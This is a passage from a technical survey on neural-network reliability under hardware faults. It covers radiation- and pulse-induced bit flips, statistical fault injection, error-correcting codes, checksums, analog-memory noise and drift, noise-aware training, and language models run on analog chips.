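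The example network shows why. Suppose the chip stores inputs and intermediate values in steps of 0.05 and weights in steps of 0.0125. At (2, 1), the accumulator for h2 then holds 40·40 + 80·20 = 3,200, which stands for 2. The answer changes once h2 reaches 3, or 4,800 in these units. Flipping any one of 19 of the accumulator's 32 bits changes the answer, because those bits are all 0 and each is worth at least 4,096. Once the chip rounds the result to 8 bits, h2 is stored as 40, and only one of the eight possible flips changes the answer. A long sum also stays in the accumulator for many clock cycles, which gives a particle more time to strike.

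The rate of changed answers also depended on the network running on the chip. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, it peaked at about 2.5% on handwritten digits and 30% on the colour photographs of CIFAR10. Jonckers and colleagues suggest that the photograph classifier, which was only 70.8% accurate, has smaller margins. This is plausible, but they did not measure the margins. Accuracy alone can't explain the results, because the fully connected network reached 96.9% on the digits and was still about ten times as sensitive as LeNet.

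In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a real accelerator, a USB device that runs image classifiers. They applied a single electromagnetic pulse per trial, then measured accuracy on 512 photographs. Each row of the table gives the outcomes of 256 trials at one sensitive spot on the chip. A collapse means accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points and did not recover until they reloaded the network.

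| Network | Time of pulse | No change | Small change | Collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During use | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | During use | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | During use | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Before use | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Before use | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Before use | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

The two ResNets nearly always worked normally, collapsed or stopped, rather than degrading gracefully. After a collapse, accuracy was at most 5%, but the device kept returning answers without an error message. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs of 22 collapses. In 12 of them, the network gave every photograph the same class. In the other ten, the outputs looked numerically normal but favoured a few classes.

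Pulses before use also caused collapses, so a network can be damaged while the device is idle. Checking the network only when it is loaded would miss this damage.

The percentages are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use, because Kučerák and colleagues had searched for a spot where pulses often caused errors. In a scan of 2,750 random positions, with the pulse applied before use, only three trials ended in a clear collapse. They tested only one device and could not tell whether the damage was in the weights, the program or the chip's settings. Software tests that flip bits only in the weights would miss damage to the program or settings.

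Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, used a neutron beam. Their network was a spiking one, whose neurons exchange short pulses over time, so its accuracy results don't transfer directly to feedforward networks. Their measurement of memory errors is more general. They counted 492 flipped bits after 1.18 × 10^11 neutrons had passed through each square centimetre. The ratio is the cross-section, the area of an imaginary target that would register one flip for every neutron that hits it:

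σ = 492 / (1.18 × 10^11 per cm²) = 4.17 × 10^−9 cm²

Random counts vary by about their square root, so the count of 492 is uncertain by about 22, or 4.5%. The cross-section has the same percentage uncertainty. Dividing the cross-section by the memory's 262,144 bits gives 1.6 × 10^−14 cm² per bit.

Engineers can use the cross-section to predict flip rates elsewhere if the neutrons there have similar energies. If 1,000 neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, this memory would have one flip about every 27 years. A network with a billion 8-bit weights in the same kind of memory would have one about every eight hours.

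Accuracy stayed close to 82% in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped abruptly in two of six runs of about four hours. Simulations that used the measured flip rate mostly showed a gradual decline. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that the abrupt drops came from faults outside the memory they had modelled. If so, the simulations had the right flip rate for that memory but left out the faults that caused the most serious failures.

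Beam tests also help decide which chips can go into space. Jonckers and colleagues cite proton tests of Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, and the Myriad X, the chip inside the Neural Compute Stick 2. They conclude from these tests that both chips are suitable only for short missions in low Earth orbit.

### How many faults to inject

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million possible single flips, and each may have a different effect on each input. Statistical fault injection tests a random sample and estimates the failure rate from it. If the true rate is p, the estimate from n independent injections has a standard error of √(p·(1 − p)/n). For a margin of error e, the sample size is

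n = z²·p·(1 − p) / e²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The rate p is unknown in advance, so testers use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604. The number hardly depends on the size of the network.

A margin of error of one percentage point is too coarse for measuring rare, disastrous bit flips. If one flip in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 9,604 flips, which is enough for that margin at 95% confidence, has a 38% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 0.03%.

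Testers also want to know which layers and bits are vulnerable, and estimating each combination separately takes many more injections. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by taking into account the value that a flip corrupts. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0 into 2, 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, 1 into infinity and 2 into 0. A test that mixes these cases needs many samples to average out the differences.

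TreeFI first records the values that occur in each layer without faults. For each bit, it divides them into intervals in which a flip changes the value by a similar amount, and it gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1. If a share W of the values falls into an interval, the number of injections there is proportional to

W·√( r·(1 − r) )

Most injections therefore target common values whose outcome is hard to predict. The final estimate weights the failure rate measured in each interval by W.

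Suppose a flip always changes the answer for 10% of the values and never for the rest. An ordinary sample needs about 3,460 injections to estimate this rate to within one percentage point, even if the tester already knows the rate is near 10%. If the intervals separate the two groups perfectly, a few injections in each are enough, because all flips within a group have the same outcome.

The next table shows how many flips in intermediate values each method needs for a margin of error of one point at 99% confidence. ResNet8 is a small convolutional network, and the DeiT networks are transformers for images.

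| Network | All faults | Earlier statistical method | TreeFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 9,437,184 | 740,354 | 34,934 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 58,097,664 | 1,664,695 | 34,816 |
| DeiT-Small | 116,195,328 | 1,749,489 | 24,254 |
| DeiT-Base | 232,390,656 | 1,781,928 | 26,970 |

TreeFI covered all of DeiT-Tiny in 6 hours and 42 minutes, while the earlier method needed over 111 hours for the first three layers. The savings were smaller for flips in weights, between 6-fold and 18-fold, because weights vary less than intermediate values.

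Bires and colleagues could check the estimates against a test of all faults only for ResNet8. On that network, TreeFI with their recommended settings was more accurate than the earlier method. But 28 of the 88 combinations of settings they tried missed the one-point target for at least one layer and bit, so the stated confidence depends on a sensible choice of risk scores. The experiments also assume one flipped bit at a time, and better sampling can't correct the estimates if that assumption is unrealistic.

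### Protections and their costs

Range limits add less overhead than most protections. Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in one classifier, AlexNet, with a version that never outputs more than 6, and the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47% to 3%. This change often requires retraining the network. A system can also check the weights themselves. Every weight of the example network lies between −1.6 and 1.6, so the system can replace −1.7 × 10^38 with 0. The score at (2, 1) then becomes 1.5 and the class stays A. The same check misses the harmful flips to −1.0 and −0.75 because both values are within the range. Ma and Bloom add that limits on intermediate values suit classifiers better than networks that estimate a quantity, where cutting off a large value can cause an error.

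Error-correcting codes work for any stored data. The memory adds check bits to each group of data bits, and a wrong bit produces a pattern in the checks that shows its position. For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough to distinguish the 71 possible error positions and the case of no error, since 2^7 = 128. An eighth check bit lets the memory detect two errors, but not correct them. The eight check bits add 12.5% to the memory needed, and the system also needs checking circuits.

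Such a code fails when one particle flips several bits in the same group. Ma and Bloom simulated particle strikes on networks trained for six estimation tasks, with a third of the strikes flipping more than one bit. They measured how much longer each protection let a network run before its error grew by a set amount and it needed a fresh copy of its weights. The code extended this time by a factor of 1.62 when the limit was a 5% increase in error, but by a factor of only 1.07 when the limit was 50%.

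Their own method, projection healing, extended it by 2.04 and 1.96. It trains the network so that each row of weights is close to a combination of a few fixed patterns. A badly damaged weight stands out from the pattern, and the method recalculates it from the others without storing spare copies. The simulation placed the bit flips from each strike side by side, which is the hardest case for the code. Memory designers can spread neighbouring cells over different groups, which would probably narrow the gap.

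Triplication stores three copies of the data and takes a majority vote on each bit. This corrects any number of flips as long as they are all in one copy. In the chip that Nijsink and colleagues tested, triplication increased the memory from 36 to 108 kilobytes but increased the logic by only about 5%.

Checksums detect errors in the arithmetic. In the example network, the sums entering the two hidden neurons are x1 − x2 and 0.5·x1 + x2, which add up to 1.5·x1. At (2, 1), the sums are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, as expected from 1.5 × 2. If the weight 0.5 becomes 0, the sums are 1 and 1, and their total is 2 instead of 3. For a layer with 100 neurons, this check adds about 1% more multiplications. After detecting an error, the chip must repeat the calculation, or reload the weights if the error is in memory. Ma and Bloom point out that a fault can also strike the checksum itself.

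Fault-aware training flips bits during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, tested it on two 8-bit image classifiers. With an allowed accuracy loss of one percentage point, a small network trained this way tolerated over 50% more flips than the same network trained normally, and a larger one, MobileNetV2, tolerated three times as many. Accuracy without faults was the same.

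Two conditions limit this result. Vinck and colleagues assumed that separate hardware protects the 32-bit values, which are the most sensitive, because flips there made training unstable. Fault-aware training therefore reduces the need for hardware protection but does not eliminate it. Vinck and colleagues also trained each network with the same number of flips it was tested with, whereas the number in a real mission is unknown and changes over time.

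For language models, Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This can detect an error that occurs in only one of the two passes, but not a bit flip in a weight, because both passes use the same wrong weight and give the same wrong answer.

Detecting a flipped weight or another lasting error requires a check against a known result. Kučerák and colleagues recommend a timer that restarts a device when it stops responding, and a test image stored with its correct output. If a camera classifies 30 images a second and reloads its network once a day, a silent collapse could produce up to 2.6 million unreliable answers. A check every minute would limit that to 1,800 if it caught the collapse. In the partial collapses on the Neural Compute Stick 2, however, the damaged network still agreed with the intact one on about 23% of images, so a single test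 image would miss about that share of these collapses. Three test images would miss about 1% if their results were independent.

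## Analog noise, drift and ageing hardware

Analog chips represent numbers by physical quantities such as currents. Almost every weight on such a chip is slightly wrong from the start, and the errors change with temperature and age. A bit flip in a digital network, by contrast, leaves most weights unchanged. Engineers accept the analog errors to save energy. According to Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, analog accelerators can multiply and add with orders of magnitude less energy than digital ones.

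### How memory cells multiply

An analog memory cell stores a weight as a conductance G, which measures how easily current flows through the cell. By Ohm's law, a voltage V across the cell produces a current

I = G·V

so the cell multiplies its input by its weight. When many cells feed one wire, their currents add up, and the wire delivers the weighted sum that a neuron needs. The weights never have to leave the memory. A conductance can't be negative, so chips often use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (2021) describes such pairs. One type of cell is phase-change memory, in which heat switches a material between a crystalline state with high conductance and a disordered state with low conductance.

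The output layer of the example network needs only two active cells. A conductance of 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts represents a value of 1. At the input (2, 1), the cell for the weight 1.5 has a conductance of 15 microsiemens and receives 0.1 volts, which gives 1.5 microamperes. The cell for the weight −0.5 has a conductance of 5 microsiemens and receives 0.2 volts, which gives 1.0 microampere on the subtracting wire. The difference is 0.5 microamperes, which represents the score of 0.5.

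Errors enter at several points.

| Source | What goes wrong | How long the error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error | The cell ends up near the intended conductance but not at it | Until the chip rewrites the cell |
| Read noise | The current fluctuates | Changes with every reading |
| Converter limits | Inputs and outputs are rounded, and large values cut off | Returns whenever the same values do |
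| Temperature | Conductances and circuits shift | As long as the temperature is different |
| Drift | The conductance falls after programming | Grows until the chip rewrites the cell |

Cutting off large values can make the result of an addition depend on its order. If the circuit that adds up the score can't go above 1.2, adding 1.5 and then −1.0 gives 0.2, while adding −1.0 first gives the correct 0.5. Klein reports a similar effect from modelling the analog chip BrainScaleS-2, where the grouping of operations could change the result.

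### Lasting errors and changing errors

Suppose each output weight of the example network has an independent relative error with a standard deviation of 10%. At (2, 1), the two products are 1.5 and 1.0, so the standard deviation of the score is

0.1·√(1.5² + 1.0²) = 0.18

The margin of 0.5 is 2.8 times the standard deviation, so the answer changes in about 0.3% of cases. With errors of 30%, the standard deviation rises to 0.54 and the answer changes in about 18% of cases.

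The 18% is a share of chips or of readings, depending on the source of the error. If the 30% is programming error, 18% of chips always get this input wrong and the others always get it right. If the 30% is read noise, every chip gets the input wrong in 18% of readings. Averaging nine readings then divides the noise by √9, from 30% to 10%, and lowers the error rate to 0.3%. Averaging does not reduce programming error, just as it does not reduce a sensor offset.

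The effect of a given percentage of noise also depends on whether the noise is scaled to each weight or, as some researchers do, to the largest weight in a group. With the second method, 10% noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on both output weights, including the small one, and the answer changes in 6.8% of cases instead of 0.3%. Two studies that both report "10% weight noise" may therefore have tested very different conditions.

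### Drift

A common model for drift in phase-change memory is the power law

G(t) = G0·(t/t0)^(−ν)

where G0 is the conductance at a reference time t0 after programming, and the exponent ν sets the speed of the drift. The loss is fast at first and then slows down, because every tenfold increase in time multiplies the conductance by the same factor.

If both output weights drift with the same exponent, the score shrinks but keeps its sign. With ν = 0.06, both weights fall to 44% of their original values by t/t0 = 10^6, and the score at (2, 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.22, so the answer is still A. But uniform drift makes the network more sensitive to noise that doesn't shrink with the weights. If the output converter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise almost never changes the answer at first, but after this drift it does so in about 1.5% of readings.

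Unequal drift alone can change the network's answer. For example, ν could be 0.06 for the first weight and 0.03 for the second. By t/t0 = 10^6, the first product would then have fallen from 1.5 to 0.655 and the second from 1.0 to 0.661, so the score would be −0.006 and the network would choose B. The score reaches zero at t/t0 = 1.5^(1/0.03), or about 740,000, which is less than nine days if t0 is one second and about 17 months if t0 is one minute. Multiplying the output by a positive correction factor can't repair this error, because it doesn't change the sign of the score.

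### Noise-aware training

The usual defence is to train the network with simulated errors of the kind it will meet on the chip:

1. Draw a random error ε for every weight, with a strength that matches measurements of the device.
2. Run the forward pass with the disturbed weights w + ε and compute the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the disturbed weights, but use it to update the clean weights w.
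4. Draw new errors for the next batch of examples and repeat.

With a learning rate η, each update is

w ← w − η·∇L(w + ε)

Updating the clean weights keeps the random errors from accumulating in them. A researcher can add the noise to intermediate values instead of weights.

A short calculation shows what the network learns from this. Let an output neuron compute the sum of the products w_i·h_i, give each weight an independent relative error with standard deviation σ, and let y be the correct output. The expected squared error is

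(Σ w_i·h_i − y)² + σ²·Σ (w_i·h_i)²

The first term is the ordinary error. The second penalises large products, especially those that cancel each other. The example network computes its score of 0.5 as 1.5 − 1.0, which gives the score a standard deviation of 0.18 under 10% noise. If the network added 0.25 and 0.25 to get the same score, the standard deviation would be 0.035.

Rasch and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, trained networks with noise modelled on the target chip. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, call this study the most comprehensive of the earlier ones.

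Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, measured the gain in simulation on CIFAR10 photographs. They added Gaussian noise of equal strength after every layer and recorded the midpoint noise level, which is the standard deviation at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its maximum to chance.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Midpoint, ordinary training | Midpoint, noise-aware training |
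|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 75% | 0.29 | 2.59 |
| VGG-11 | 87.7% | 0.15 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.9% | 0.49 | 3.02 |

The midpoint rose by a factor of 6 to 19. With ordinary training, VGG-11 was more fragile than the much smaller LeNet-5. ResNet-18 was the most robust of the three, although noise entered it at the most places. Its skip connections probably helped by carrying values past some of the noisy layers, but the study did not test this by removing them.

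Storing values in fewer bits also helped the ordinarily trained networks if all intermediate values used the same fixed step size. A 4-bit ResNet-18 had a midpoint of up to 0.67. Using fewer bits made noise-aware training neither more nor less effective, so a network can be both compressed and trained for noise.

These gains would be smaller in practice. At the midpoint, ResNet-18 is right on only about 48% of images, so 3.02 is far above any noise level a user would accept. The test also used a separate network for each noise level, trained at exactly that level, and a single network can't match all of them. The factor depends on training details too. *Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022), an earlier study by the same research group, found a midpoint of 1.62 to 1.95 for LeNet-5 on the same photographs.

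A more basic problem with noise of a fixed size is that the network can reduce its effect by making its own values larger. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the example network's score of 0.5 changes the answer in 16% of cases. Multiplying both output weights by ten raises the score to 5, and the same noise is harmless. On a real chip, the largest weight already uses the highest available conductance, so it would produce the same current whether it was 1.5 or 15, and the noise would matter just as much. Jacobson and colleagues therefore scale their noise with the largest weight, so that scaling up the weights doesn't reduce the noise's effect.

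### Which layers are most sensitive

Borras and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time to check whether networks use larger values in this way. They trained small networks on four image datasets and one set of spoken commands, in more than 490,000 runs.

The pattern depended on batch normalisation, which rescales intermediate values to a standard deviation of about 1. In networks that used it, the first and last layers were less robust, and noise directly after a layer with trainable weights did much less harm than noise elsewhere. Such a layer can produce values with a standard deviation of, say, 20. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is small by comparison, and remains so when the normalisation that follows divides both by 20. The same noise added after normalisation is about as large as the values themselves. Consistent with this explanation, the weights were on average 13 to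 51 times as large as in networks whose weights had to stay between −1 and 1.

Without batch normalisation, the weights hardly grew and the networks were less robust to noise in a single layer. Layers near the input were again sensitive, but the last two layers tolerated the most noise. Borras and colleagues point out that the output has only ten values, so less noise enters there, and that the large layer before it can add many small weights into a large value. The common advice to protect the first and last layers therefore doesn't hold for every network, and engineers should measure the sensitivity of the network they are using.

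Running a layer several times and averaging the results reduces its read noise, and measuring sensitivity shows which layers need the most runs. Borras and colleagues compared running every layer twice with allocating the same total number of runs according to each layer's sensitivity. Allocating runs by sensitivity raised accuracy from 68.2% to 87.1% for a fully connected digit classifier without batch normalisation, and from 57.2% to 62.4% for LeNet-5 on photographs. The smallest gain was 2 percentage points. The simulated noise changed with every run, so these gains do not extend to programming errors, which stay the same between runs.

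In some layers, noise that multiplied each value by a random factor lowered accuracy by no more than 10 points, even when the factors had a standard deviation of 10^10. The networks had learned to use only two kinds of value, zero and large. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the later layers could still tell the two apart. Borras and colleagues confirmed this by replacing all values of each kind with a single number, which barely changed the accuracy.

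This tolerance is unlikely to help much on a real chip. It required a later layer with batch normalisation to process the values, and it disappeared when strong fixed-size noise came before the multiplication. When noise affected all layers at once, every network reached its midpoint at a noise standard deviation below 1.

### When the chip is noisier than expected

Matching the training noise to the chip sounds like the best policy, but Jacobson and colleagues argue that somewhat stronger training noise is better. They derive a bound of the form

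expected loss on new data with noise σ_test ≤ training loss with noise σ_train + h(‖w‖² / σ_train²)

for σ_train greater than σ_test, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and h is an increasing function. Stronger training noise raises the first term on the right but lowers the second, so the lowest bound may lie above the noise level of the chip. The bound shows that this is possible, not that it happens.

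They tested it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The noise levels below are fractions of the largest weight in each filter, and the accuracies are percentages.

| Noise in use | Trained without noise | Trained at the same level | Best training level | Gain over same level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 points |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 points |
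| 0.05 | 56.2 | 70.4 | 0.06 | 0.6 points |
| 0.07 | 47.1 | 59.4 | 0.08 | 2.0 points |

Most of the benefit comes from training with any noise at all. More noise adds little except at the highest level, and with only three training runs per setting, the smaller differences could be chance. The strongest training noise tested was 0.08, so the best level for the last row may be higher.

If a chip's noise level is uncertain, it is much safer to guess too high than too low when training the network. A network trained for noise of 0.02 but used at 0.07 reached 50.1%, 9 points below the matched network. One trained at 0.08 and used at 0.02 lost only 1.4 points.

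Starting training without noise and then gradually adding it helped more than using a higher constant level. At a noise level of 0.07, the gradual increase raised accuracy from 61.4% to 65.3%. Jacobson and colleagues explain that strong noise early in training pushes the network into regions where the gradient is tiny and learning stalls.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which disturbs the weights in the most harmful direction instead of a random one. It gave higher accuracy than random noise at low noise levels (79.1% against 77.7% at 0.02) and lower accuracy at high ones (53.6% against 61.4% at 0.07). Simulations of two real types of memory cell showed the same pattern. For resistive memory, which has large errors, accuracy was 65.6% with ordinary training, at most 68.4% with sharpness-aware minimisation and 74.3% with gradually increasing random noise. For a type of flash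 memory with errors about a tenth as large, accuracy was already 79.3% with ordinary training. Sharpness-aware minimisation with a gradually increasing disturbance raised this to 80.8%, but random noise lowered it slightly in every setting. Jacobson and colleagues write that both methods improved on ordinary training, but random noise did so only for the resistive memory.

A chip's noise may also vary during use. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, therefore draw a new noise strength for every training image:

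σ ~ N(α·σ_ref, θ)

Here σ_ref is the noise measured on the chip, α is about 0.45 and the standard deviation θ is roughly 0.4·σ_ref. They tested each network at noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0 and divided the area under its accuracy curve by the area under the best possible curve, which is obtained by training a separate network for each level. The next table gives this ratio for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10.

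| Reference noise | Constant training noise | Varying training noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 1.1 | 75.9% | 96.0% |
| 2.1 | 83.7% | 97.0% |

Accuracy at the reference noise stayed within about one point of the accuracy with constant noise, so the wider tolerance came with almost no loss of accuracy there. The abstract describes the improvement as an increase in robustness from 72.3% to 97.3%, but these percentages are shares of the best possible curve, not accuracies. The low values in the first row partly reflect the test range, because few chips with a measured noise of 0.1 will reach 3.0.

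With this method, most training images receive less noise than the reference level. At σ_ref = 1.1, only about 9% receive more. Because the noise here has a fixed size, occasional strong noise may be enough to make the network use larger values, which then protect it at all noise levels. This could explain why the method works despite the advice to train with extra noise. Whether the method works as well when noise grows with the weights remains to be tested.

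### Language models on physical chips

All these training results come from simulations, mostly with independent Gaussian errors, but physical chips have also run fairly large networks. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023) describes a chip with 34 arrays of phase-change memory. It ran a small keyword-spotting network that had been trained for the hardware, and was also used for a speech recognition network with 45 million weights that had no such training. The larger network needed more than 140 million memory cells, or about three per weight. The chip had no digital processor, so some of the remaining calculations took place off the chip.

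Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, ran language models with 8 billion weights on a cluster of 16 analog flash-memory chips. The chips did the large matrix multiplications, and digital hardware did the rest. The chips' errors corresponded to a relative weight noise of about 15%. At that level, the example network would give the wrong answer at (2, 1) on about 3% of chips.

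Feng and colleagues compared two ways of generating text. Llama-3 is an ordinary language model, which can't change a token once it has generated it. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts with a sequence of blanks and fills in its most confident predictions first. The table gives the share of GSM8K maths problems each model solved.

| Model | Digital | Analog chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 74.8% | 51.2% |
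| LLaDA 8B, 64 steps | 38.1% | 22.7% |
| LLaDA 8B, 256 steps | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA 8B, 512 steps | 74.1% | 71.2% |

LLaDA lost far less than Llama-3 when it ran with enough steps, but going from 64 to 512 steps raised the time per answer from 0.73 to 5.58 seconds and the energy used almost eightfold.

The many steps probably don't average out the noise, because the weight errors are the same in every step and, in simulation, drawing new errors at each step gave no consistent advantage. Feng and colleagues think the delay helps because an uncertain token can wait until more of the text is in place. In a small model, they forced a token into the text either at the start or after eight rounds. Forcing it later reduced the share of mismatches in the rest of the text from 84% to 27%. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

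Llama-3 and LLaDA also differ in training data and in the number of worked examples in the prompt. A fairer comparison used pairs of small models with matched training. At 125 million weights, the analog chips raised the loss of the ordinary model by 0.75% and that of the diffusion model by 0.19%. The diffusion model again degraded less, but both effects are small.

The paper's provisional limit is a 2% relative loss of quality, which allows weight noise of only 3% for Llama-3 and 9% for LLaDA. The chips' noise was 15%, so neither model was close to its digital quality at the standard setting of 256 steps. The noise model that Feng and colleagues used for their larger simulations closely matched the distribution of errors measured on the chips. This match doesn't show whether errors in neighbouring cells or in the same column occur together, which can matter as much as the size of the errors.

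The 8-billion-weight models were published versions without noise-aware training, which might close part of the gap. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) describe a general method for adapting language models to analog hardware. They report that Phi-3-mini and a Llama model with one billion weights performed about as well under analog noise as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values, a lower standard than the original models.

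Retraining all the weights of a large model takes a lot of compute. A less demanding approach leaves them unchanged in the analog memory and trains a small set of additional weights, called low-rank adapters, to compensate for the errors. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that this raised the accuracy of an analog Llama 3.1 8B on a reasoning task from 38.0% to 70.7%, leaving a gap of about 15% to the digital version. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, found that reshaping the inputs before they enter the analog arrays also helps, because limited converter precision and input noise add errors there.

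### Low voltage and ageing

Digital chips can also trade accuracy for energy. The energy a digital circuit uses to switch grows roughly with the square of the supply voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves about 19%. But if the voltage is too low, some memory cells no longer store bits reliably. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz and colleagues (2021) trained networks with random bit errors in their weights and kept the weights within a narrow range, so that the networks could tolerate lower voltages. On CIFAR10, this saved about 20% of the energy with an accuracy loss of at most one percentage point, or about 30% with a loss of 2.5 points. Because the training errors were random, the networks' robustness wasn't specific to one chip's pattern of weak cells.

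Ageing is harder to prepare for because it can change both the size and the pattern of the errors. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* lists ageing and temperature among the reasons noise levels change, but simulates only stronger or weaker random noise. This covers an old chip whose readings fluctuate more, but not weights that move steadily in different directions, as in the drift example, where the noise level can stay the same while the answer changes.

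A stored test input, which can expose silent faults in digital chips, can also reveal such a change if the test records the score as well as the class. In the example with unequal drift, the network still chooses the correct class at t/t0 = 100,000, but its score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.04, which leaves time to reprogram the weights before the answer changes.

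## Whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to another

A harsh environment can disturb sensors and electronics at the same time, but most training methods prepare a network for only one disturbance. If protection against one disturbance also helped against others, it would save a lot of work. Protection against one sensor disturbance often doesn't help against another. For example, training for lost channels did little against noise. There is a mathematical reason to expect some carry-over between robustness to input changes and robustness to weight changes, though mainly in one direction.

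### An input error as a weight error

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, so a 5% error in the input has the same effect as a 5% error in the weight. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, write this as

w·(x + ε) = (w∘ξ)·x, with ξ_i = 1 + ε_i/x_i

where ε is the input error and ∘ multiplies each weight by its own factor. If the example network reads (1.9, 1.1) instead of (2, 1), the factors are 0.95 and 1.1. The first neuron's weights, 1 and −1, become 0.95 and −1.1, and 0.95·2 − 1.1·1 = 0.8, the same as 1.9 − 1.1.

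If an answer survives every change of up to 9% in each first-layer weight, it also survives every change of up to 9% in each reading. At (2, 1), the example network's limits are 9.1% for the four first-layer weights and 11.1% for the two readings. Surviving errors in the readings does not guarantee surviving equally large errors in the weights. An error in a reading has the same effect as scaling that reading's weight in every first-layer neuron by the same factor, while faulty weights can change independently.

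The guarantee also has gaps. No weight change can reproduce noise on a reading of 0, such as a black pixel. The weight error that matches a given offset also depends on the input, so an offset of 0.3 corresponds to an error of 30% at a reading of 1 but only 3% at a reading of 10. Convolutional networks use the same weights at every position in the image, so a single set of changed weights can't reproduce noise that differs from pixel to pixel.

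### Training with disturbed weights

Trinh and colleagues prove a bound for simple feedforward networks. For every corruption, there are factors ξ and a constant C for which

loss on corrupted data with weights w ≤ loss on clean data with weights w∘ξ + (C/2)·‖w‖²

The proof assumes that the corruption is bounded, meaning it never moves an input further than some fixed distance, and that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient with respect to the input changes at a limited rate. The first assumption holds for any image with a fixed pixel range, but C may be so large for a severe corruption that the bound is useless. Strictly speaking, ReLU networks violate the second assumption. For example, the gradient of the example network's score jumps from (−0.25, −0.5) to (1.25, −2.0) when x1 rises above x2.

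The bound applies to the particular factors that match a corruption, and nobody knows these in advance. DAMP, the training method of Trinh and colleagues, therefore multiplies every weight by a random factor with mean 1. This is in effect noise-aware training with percentage errors, used to protect against corrupted inputs. It relies on a third assumption, that training against simulated disturbances also helps against real corruptions. The argument was meant to establish much of this, so the case for DAMP depends on experiments.

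The next table gives error rates in per cent on ImageNet photographs. Mintun and colleagues chose the "new corruptions" to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. ViT-S is a small vision transformer. SAM is sharpness-aware minimisation, and ASAM is a version that scales its disturbance to the size of each weight.

| Network and training | Clean | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
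| ResNet-50, dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50, DAMP | 23.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 71.1 |
| ResNet-50, SAM | 23.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50, ASAM | 22.8 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 72.3 |
| ViT-S, dropout | 28.7 | 66.9 | 64.8 | 81.2 |
| ViT-S, DAMP | 23.8 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 68.4 |
| ViT-S with data augmentation, dropout | 20.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 56.3 |
| ViT-S with data augmentation, DAMP | 20.1 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 54.2 |

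For ResNet-50, DAMP lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 3.1 points with almost no change on clean images. It helped about as much on the new corruptions, which suggests that the gain doesn't require the training and test disturbances to be similar. The transformer improved by 11.3 points, but its clean error also fell by 5 points, so part of this gain comes from better overall accuracy. When training already included data augmentation, DAMP improved the result by only 1.5 points.

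Changing the training images works much better than DAMP. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C by about 19 points. But DAMP takes no more compute than ordinary training and doesn't require choosing image operations.

Training that added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, instead of multiplying the weights by noise, was only slightly better than ordinary training. The networks may have offset the added noise by using larger weights.

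*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar partial carry-over from disturbed weights to attacked inputs. An image classifier with ordinary training was right on 76.0% of clean images and 3.4% of attacked ones. Training with SAM, which disturbs only the weights, raised these figures to 78.7% and 25.4%. Adversarial training reached 52% to 58% on attacked images, but only 58% to 64% on clean ones.

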